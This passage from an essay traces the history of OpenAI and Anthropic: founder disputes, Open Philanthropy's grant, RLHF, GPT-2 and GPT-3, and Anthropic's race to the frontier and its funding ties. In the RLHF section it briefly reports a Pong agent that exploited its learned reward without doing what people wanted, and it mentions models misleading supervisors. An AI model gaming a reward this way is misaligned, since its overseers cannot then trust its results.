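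By 2017 the founders had the same suspicion of one another. They had concluded that they needed far more money than donations would bring, and were negotiating over a for-profit company. One draft gave Musk 51.2% of the shares, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control, which he said would change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also wrote that they did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough, and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

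The fear of a single ruler is a poor basis for cooperation, because it applies to whoever is in charge. It gave Musk and Altman a reason not to leave AGI to Hassabis, and two years later gave their partners a reason not to leave it to Musk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has blamed this fear for wrecking Hassabis's single-team plan. According to Windows Central, Kokotajlo believes Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator. The messages support this best for Musk. Altman's first email was about Google and did not mention Hassabis, and the earliest record of Sutskever's fear is from 2017.

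In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla, whose cars might one day earn enough to pay for the research, and Musk agreed. The others disagreed, and he left the board in February.

Around then Zilis sent Musk a plea about Hassabis, which Field includes among the trial exhibits. She thought a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and said it felt irresponsible not to find a way. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. Zilis did not ask anyone to slow AI in general. Two months later OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with any careful project that got close to AGI first, but Musk and Zilis evidently did not regard DeepMind as that kind of project.

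In December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind. He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Altman replied that he had a good plan to raise the money.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

The founders were worrying about money in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the safety community's largest funder, recommended its three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another member for overseeing safety and governance. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

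Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the field and employing top researchers, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

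Open Philanthropy also admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original case for distributing AI widely, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It thought wide distribution might either reduce or increase the risk. OpenAI's later statements had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's position, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They could help Karnofsky learn what was happening inside OpenAI, but they also made it harder for outsiders to trust his judgement that the lab deserved the money.

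The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, doubted that the money mattered much to OpenAI either. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but OpenAI already had rich backers. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously approval. The grant publicly put a leading funder of AI safety on the side of a company that was also making AI more capable.

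Hoffman was probably right about the approval, but the money looks more important now than it did then. Musk's donations eventually totaled about $38 million, not much more than this one grant. In August 2017 he told his money manager to keep withholding his usual $5 million a quarter. The grant's $10 million a year was substantial for a non-profit whose main donor was pulling out, and it helped keep the lab going.

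It is harder to tell whether the board seat restrained OpenAI. In September 2017 Zilis reported that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the proposed move to a for-profit, and had perhaps offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, and the founders had already fallen out over control, so Karnofsky's objection may have had little to do with their decision to keep the non-profit. OpenAI created a profit-making arm anyway in March 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board, but kept it under the non-profit's control and limited investors' returns. Karnofsky has since defended the seat as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early time, while accepting that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare.

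### The 2026 trial

Musk's case against OpenAI came before a federal jury in California in late April 2026. The defendants were Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's investor Microsoft, and the claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. Musk argued, in essence, that he had funded a charity and the others had turned it into a business.

The trial added more about motives than about events. Several of the most revealing messages, including Altman's proposal for a Safety Board and Zilis's plea, came out as exhibits. Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years and was "fixated" on him. He recalled a dinner about AI with Altman and Musk, where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was whether Hassabis was evil. Brockman was a defendant and had a reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails largely support his account.

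Altman denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. He testified that Musk had felt he needed "total control" of any for-profit version and had speculated about passing it on to his children, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Altman also said Musk had offered him a seat on Tesla's board if OpenAI became part of the company, and that he had refused because he did not think Tesla shared OpenAI's mission.

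On 18 May the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the founders had made him a binding promise or whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. A win for Musk would not have settled whether the world needed a second lab, because he was suing over what OpenAI had become, and he had done as much as anyone to start it.

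## Safety researchers and the scaling of GPT at OpenAI

By the time Musk went to court, OpenAI was valuable because of its language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text and can then write, translate and answer questions. People who had come to OpenAI to work on safety built much of this technology, and several of them went on to found Anthropic. Their work seeded AI development more directly than a grant or an introduction to an investor.

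### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. With a crude rule, the robot may earn a high score without doing what its owner wanted. They linked this problem to the larger worry, popularised by Bostrom, that powerful AI might pursue the wrong goal.

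Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices:

1. The program acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip, and training adjusts the scores until the clips that people prefer tend to have higher totals.
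4. The program trains against the reward model, trying to earn the highest predicted score.
5. People compare new clips of the improved program, and the cycle repeats.

If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the reward model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. The chess rating system turns the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way. Once the reward model was good enough, it could score attempts that no person had seen, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

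Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, without anyone having to define a backflip. But when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally forever. To prevent this, people had to keep checking the program's behaviour as it changed.

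The method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), appeals to both safety researchers and product managers because both want machines to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. For a company selling a chatbot, the goal is to give answers that its customers will like. With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and the rest of the procedure stays much the same. Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a practical one, hoping to serve "complex human values" and to make feedback affordable. They put the cost of training on an Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour. A competitor could learn both the whole method and its low cost from their paper.

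"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had six authors, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later helped found Anthropic, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, so OpenAI's safety researchers were publishing with one of its founders while Musk was treating the company as a mortal threat. This is good early evidence that safety researchers worked together across the rivalry between the two labs, although neither lab gave up much of an advantage by publishing a joint paper on teaching a simulated robot to do backflips.

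### GPT-2 and its staged release

Christiano wanted to use the method on language. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of the work, he recalls that he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype in mid-2017, but that it did not look promising enough to pursue. Radford built the first GPT in 2018, using the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers had published the year before.

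Amodei saw a use for it in safety research. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". His safety researchers worked with Radford on larger models, which led to GPT-2. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Jack Clark, another future founder of Anthropic, was a co-author.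 OpenAI monitored online forums and gave four outside institutions access to the model for research on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical skill, but no clear evidence that anyone had misused the model. They admitted that misuse by a government would be harder to detect.

The delay did not keep the method secret. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2, but decided not to publish his model after talking to other researchers. A company with a much larger budget could have started copying GPT-2 in February.

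The staged release may have mattered more as an example. According to OpenAI, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in steps, and the start-up Hugging Face held back some of its models. These groups may have had their own reasons, but their caution suggests that a norm was spreading beyond the safety community. The norm was also fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI tried to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

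### The scaling laws and GPT-3

Scaling means making a model more capable by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much each of these helps. They trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found

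L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076,

where N꜀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 16%. Data and computing power followed similar curves. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off, and the shape of the network made surprisingly little difference.

This was very useful to a competitor. A huge training run had been a gamble, but now a lab could train some small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a much larger one. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

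Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, four of the paper's ten authors, later helped found Anthropic. The paper thanks Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, among others, for discussions and comments. Other researchers also found these patterns. The paper cites several earlier studies of scaling and notes that another group published similar predictions about model and data size just after the work was finished.

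GPT-3 followed in May. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Shown some English sentences with French translations, it would translate the next one. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, nearly ten times as much as the largest version of T5, a Google language model. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.)

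The list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper shows what members of the safety community did. Amodei "designed and led the research". Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving, Brown and Ben Mann helped build it, and Clark led the analysis of its ethical impacts. All six were among Anthropic's founders.

According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. This was a smaller version of Hassabis's old plan for DeepMind, and it failed sooner. Brown and colleagues published the model's dimensions, its mixture of training data and many of its settings. In June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and Amodei apparently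 felt that Altman had misled him.

Rivals also learned that scaling had worked, which may have been more useful to them than any of the settings. Other researchers had recently argued that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Doubling model size had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 beat the record on that test by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, and several expected the trend to continue.

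### Did human feedback speed AI up?

OpenAI later used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. A blog post, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, pointed out that a version with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At least for following instructions, a method from safety research had improved the model as much as a hundredfold increase in size.

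Christiano still defended the work in 2023. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He argued that other people would have developed training from human feedback once it mattered commercially, and that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well.

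Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no lab except OpenAI and Anthropic had set up the process. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and a stronger underlying model. After they compared assumptions, their views were closer than they had sounded. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had sped AI up by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

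Their evidence was messy. Christiano saw only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained by imitation and one trained against a reward model. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023 and had apparently launched without this kind of training. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter blamed its behavior on careless work. Given the InstructGPT result, it is hard to call human feedback unimportant to products, though imitation might have achieved much of the same gain.

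One reader objected that if others would have done the work anyway, it could not have helped safety much either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. He was right, but this applies to the harm as well, because product teams also get the methods sooner. He conceded that most of the follow-up safety techniques had not worked well on GPT-3 and only seemed to start working later, so researchers could perhaps have waited. He also thought critics had picked the wrong target, and that the big argument that the safety community had done harm was that its members helped train language models at all.

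### Was scaling inevitable?

Amodei's team expected another company to scale language models soon if OpenAI did not. In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the frontier labs who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, replied that nobody else was prepared to do it. Even after GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade the company's leaders to pool its computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT. Chinese companies held back too, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there would have got $1 billion for such a vague goal. Ellen added that OpenAI might have run out of computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 after a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 softened Bill Gates's opposition.

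Google's record supports Ellen's claim about willingness, but not the one about knowledge. Google had invented the Transformer, and its 2018 model BERT set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" of ever larger language models. The largest T5 model, in 2019, had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. Its training data came from a collection of web text that Brown and colleagues put at nearly a trillion words, so Ellen is wrong that training on a library-sized collection was unheard of. By early 2020 Google also had a chatbot that it would not release, though it published much of the research.

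Companies other than Google were also candidates. Nvidia had trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020. Companies outside the safety community had raised the record parameter count elevenfold in a year. At that pace, one of them might have matched GPT-3 a year or so after OpenAI did, if its executives had been willing to pay. They might well have refused, because each increase in size cost much more than the last and few executives saw what they would get for the money.

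DeepMind is a weaker example of a lab that might have scaled language models independently, because it had heard the case for scaling from Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought with him that made this case. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into language models because of GPT-3.

The argument that someone else would soon have done the same work is a fairly good defence of GPT-2 and the scaling laws, since others were close behind on both. It is a weaker defence of GPT-3, which was a deliberate leap in scale that better-funded companies had declined to make.

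### Safety research on the best models

Another defence is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. They cannot learn how a more capable model might mislead its supervisors by studying one that can barely hold a conversation. Christiano argued that researchers should try basic solutions before harder ones, and expected most useful safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to being dangerous.

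Ellen replied that Amodei's circle mostly achieved superficial improvements, which customers and regulators would have forced on any company. The plan also depended on OpenAI's leaders holding models back, but they did not. Ellen also thought that researchers who scaled models while promoting their safety work made it look as if safety could keep up. Even friendlier assessments of human feedback are mixed. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* credits it with new capabilities but says it still "faces many old problems".

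Experience supports the claim that small models were not enough for safety research. Christiano had expected methods such as debate, in which AIs argue so that people can judge them better, to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100, so even the full GPT-3 would have been too small. But the argument that safety research needs larger models has no obvious stopping point, because the best model for it may always be the next one. The argument is also a much better reason to build a large model than to publish the instructions for building it.

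### Using up spare hardware

The last defence is that scaling GPT helped avoid a compute overhang, which Altman also talked about. If every lab held back for years while chips got cheaper, the first to change its mind could buy an enormous jump in capability at once. In hindsight, Christiano thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

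Ellen answered that labs add to the stock of hardware as well as using it up, because their demand leads Nvidia to make more chips and Microsoft to build more data centres. A reckless company can use the same argument, and Ellen pointed to Altman's plans for chip factories. Ellen also objected that the argument treats AGI as inevitable or desirable, when societies have banned technologies before.

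His point about demand is persuasive for the years after ChatGPT, but probably less so for 2020, when using ten thousand chips for one model seemed absurd to many people in the field. A bigger problem for this defence is that GPT-3 was not a gradual step. It took roughly a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2, little more than a year later, and most of the increase must have come from spending more, because chips do not improve that fast. The case for gradual progress supports the colleagues who wanted smaller steps better than it supports Amodei. He could reply that a sudden jump was harmless while models were still weak, and that it left less room for a dangerous one later.

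By the end of 2020 he had fallen out with Altman and was leaving OpenAI, along with several people who had built GPT-3.

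## Anthropic's founding and its move to the frontier

Dario Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) counts seven founders. Former employees told her that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman. In *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Harvey (2026) summarises an investigation by Keach Hagey for the *Wall Street Journal* and instead describes a personal falling-out that grew into an ideological split.

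The two motives are hard to separate. Amodei had wanted OpenAI to scale quickly and release slowly, and releasing slowly depended on Altman. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it, Amodei had reason to doubt Altman both as a colleague and as someone who would hold back releases.

The group had built the largest models themselves and had no objection to larger ones, so anyone who knew their work should have expected them to continue. But by founding another lab, they did what Musk and Altman had done in 2015, when the two started a competitor to DeepMind because they distrusted the people who controlled it.

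### What the founders set up, and who paid for it

Anthropic introduced itself as a company that would combine safety research with scaling. It had a safety team before it had a product. Amodei later told Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

The founders also wanted a company that investors could not easily control. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who can elect some of the directors. By late 2024 the trust could choose three of the five. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a similar arrangement without success. But the trust may be weaker in practice than on paper. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms, and its choices for the board have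 included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is known for building a huge company rather than for work on AI risk.

Anthropic's first funding came largely from the safety community. On 28 May 2021 the company announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, according to the website Neuron Makers. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Remmelt Ellen, the critic who blamed Amodei's circle for scaling GPT, says that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky was by then married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

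About a year later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, four times as much as the whole first round. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX came after the original backers and bought shares without votes, though people sometimes list Bankman-Fried among those backers. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid a fraud for which Bankman-Fried went to prison, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 to repay customers.

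### The case for a safety-minded lab at the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic explained its approach in an essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. Its main argument was that researchers might find the most serious problems only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One example was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Small models criticise too poorly for this to work. Christiano's experience with the debate method at OpenAI supports the point about large models.

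Another argument is that a careful company which also succeeds commercially will lead its competitors to adopt better safety practices. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". In October 2026 he defended it in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, writing that he had repeatedly learned that it works far better for a company at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

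The last argument is that building AI gives a lab influence over policy. Legislators ask AI companies which rules they could accept, and when one lab says it can comply with a strict rule, it is harder for the others to claim they can't. Amodei's best example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. He says Anthropic played a key role in passing it when this was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

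Anthropic's record on SB 1047, an earlier California bill, is less flattering. The 2024 bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Anthropic lobbied against letting the state enforce the rule before any harm had occurred, and against creating a new agency to oversee it. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. Ellen thinks the support came too late. A respected lab can evidently help weaken a law as well as strengthen one, and its reputation for caution makes its advice more persuasive in either case.

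These arguments do not all require the same position in the race. A researcher studying how advanced models misbehave needs a model close to the best, but does not need to be first or to sell the model. A company has more influence over rivals and governments, however, when it has the best products. Anthropic's early statements relied mostly on the research argument, which is compatible with staying a little behind, but by 2026 Amodei was relying mostly on the influence argument, which is a reason to lead.

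All of them also assume that extra care can solve the problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the dangers are serious but its methods can handle them. If the dangers go well beyond what those methods can handle, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In that case, a more careful lab might cause the same disaster a few months later.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

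Some early supporters believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier at all. Moskovitz said so in a public comment that later disappeared. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for taking scaling seriously early, discussed the matter with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He came away thinking Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell only its second-best ones. He also understood that it would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly had the same impression.

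When a LessWrong regular brought up Moskovitz's belief at a social event, several Anthropic employees said there had never been an explicit commitment to hold back. By one account, holding back might have been a de facto priority a couple of years earlier. The regular later suggested that Moskovitz and Branwen might have read too much into what Amodei said, or that Amodei might have been unclear, changed his mind, chosen vague words to reassure an important investor, lied, or confused himself. The regular thought that even an honest misunderstanding was bad, because Amodei was raising huge sums to build something dangerous and a major backer had misunderstood the plan.

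The written record is much less definite than these memories. *Core Views* set no limit on what Anthropic might release. It said that Anthropic must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also promised that the company would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and mentioned that Anthropic had kept its chatbot private in 2022, when the gap between it and public models was larger. In an early interview, the company's leadership had also said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models. But *Core Views* warned that excessive caution could leave the most careful researchers stuck with models far behind the best.

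The essay said more firmly that Anthropic should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary, and that if the evidence was bad, the company's job would be to sound the alarm. Yet in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the view that people will have no way to control the technology. A critic can reasonably ask what Anthropic would count as evidence. This seems a better complaint than the one about the frontier, because Anthropic put this commitment in writing.

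A month after *Core Views*, the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic had shown to investors. In the deck, Anthropic said it wanted to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic could train such a model without releasing it, so the plan did not strictly contradict what Branwen remembered. But investors who put in billions want the company to have something to sell, and the prediction that others would be unable to catch up is an argument for racing.

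Anthropic's first two public models trailed OpenAI's best. Ellen notes that this might have been deliberate, or that Anthropic might have had nothing better to release. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus with test results that put it ahead of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. Forum members argued about whether this mattered. One called the results advertising and doubted that a small lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out, would speed anyone up. Another replied that rivals respond to a perceived lead, and that early users found the model noticeably better.

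Anthropic probably did not break a written promise, and none has surfaced. But three people independently remember much the same assurance, which is fairly good evidence that Amodei said something close to it. Branwen's memory is the strongest evidence because he described the policy in detail, including the part about training frontier models in private, which someone who only heard what he hoped to hear might have left out. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, is more charitable. He thinks the company's reluctance was genuine, because it had made a real sacrifice by holding back, and that benefiting from sincere reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. That is fair to Amodei's character, but it does not help people decide whether to rely on what he says in the future.

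By November 2026 Anthropic was at the frontier, not holding back to second place. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI, a broad index of capability, and three points ahead on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Calvin's complaints that autumn included $500 billion of deals for computing power and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the deals ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled the comment better. But the comment fits what he was saying about the race to the top, and it is nearly the opposite of the policy that Branwen remembered from 2022.

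### Tallinn, Dai and Hatfield-Dodds

Ellen concluded his September 2025 essay by calling the safety community's support for Anthropic's founding a mistake. He granted that the company had released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but wrote that "less reckless" is still reckless. Several people with a direct stake in the question replied.

Tallinn did not think his investment had brought Anthropic into existence. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He believed the founders had not wanted investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He acknowledged that being able to point to sympathetic investors might have helped the company hire.

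He is probably right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. DeepMind had struggled to find investors in 2010, but Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3, and the first round included Schmidt, who came from outside the community. If he is right, Tallinn and Moskovitz did little to add a competitor to the race. Their money let Anthropic do research for a time without much pressure to sell anything. This suggests that it did more to soften the race than to seed it, although the softening did not last long. The founders and nearly all the early staff were much harder to replace than the investors.

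Tallinn accepted as fair one objection to his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Some decision theorists think people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. An investor who thinks "someone else would pay" should then consider that other investors may be thinking the same, and that the founders would have a harder time if they all refused. In the policy's defence, Tallinn said that his donations grow with his wealth, and that the world needs them more if AI advances quickly. AI shares are worth most in that case, so they work as a kind of insurance. But he acknowledged that he could not easily sell shares in a private company, so the money might come too late if AI arrived very soon.

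Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn linked Dai's refusal to the argument about people who reason alike, but Dai said this was not his reason. He suspects that people's decisions are too messy for us to infer much about one person's choice from another's, and in practice he relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

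Tallinn had also hesitated over what investing would signal. He had talked to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, around when he invested. But when he imagined a world in which he had refused, it did not seem obviously better. Tallinn and Dai mostly agree about the facts. Tallinn asked what difference his money would make, and Dai also asked how owning the shares would affect him.

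Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, rejected the whole essay. He said that many of its factual claims were wrong, that it drew on unreliable sources, and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He did not have time to go through the errors. He also said that, before joining or when new policies appeared, he had written down conditions under which he would quit. They include a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's safety policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the trust without a good replacement. He had also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay.

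One commenter asked Hatfield-Dodds what would count as a violation if Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it became too expensive. Another thought the trust might keep its formal power while the company's leaders had most of the influence over whom it appointed. Hatfield-Dodds thought some of this criticism drew on inaccurate reporting. His conditions are useful because other people can hold him to them, but they work better against a sudden, obvious betrayal than against a series of small changes that each follow the rules.

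### Shares, jobs and friendships

Dai's worry about bias has become more pressing as the shares have risen. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nolan reports that the value had fallen towards $1 trillion by the end of the month, which would make 1% of the company worth about $10 billion.

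Much of this wealth belongs to people who may give it to AI safety. Émile Torres, a former effective altruist and one of the movement's harshest critics, predicts in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the movement will receive billions of dollars. Torres goes too far in calling Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation, since it now has more than 5,000 employees and gets most of its capital from ordinary investors. But the prediction is plausible, because some of the staff have pledged to give their shares away. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a growing share of the movement's money goes to other effective altruists. If both are right, the funding of many organisations that examine Anthropic will depend on its share price, even if no donor ever asks them for a favour.

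Anthropic seems aware of how wealth can affect its own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that interviewers have been asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. It is a good question, but an ambitious candidate can guess the right answer, and people may feel differently once they own shares.

Jobs and friendships connect the same people. The Amodeis once shared a house with Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy used to sit on Anthropic's board. The careers charity 80,000 Hours still sends people to the company, though its job board appears to list mainly roles with some connection to safety. A young researcher who wants to work on alignment may find Anthropic the most attractive place to apply, and may also have a funder who invested in it and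 a friend who works there.

It is hard to know how much criticism these ties have prevented, because people rarely say that they have kept quiet. One newcomer to the field reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy, out of concern for the effect on Anthropic, made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws. That is hearsay. Ngo's admission that he once downvoted a forum post on the subject is better evidence, because he was describing his own behaviour and had acted without being threatened or paid.

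### Williams and Carlsmith

On the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. Williams also thinks the movement has become too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. This second criticism is about values, so it would still apply if effective altruists had no financial stake in AI companies.

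Carlsmith is a useful test of the first charge, because he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he was going to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He wanted to influence the written guidance on how Claude should behave, which he thought might matter in many ways nobody had yet foreseen.

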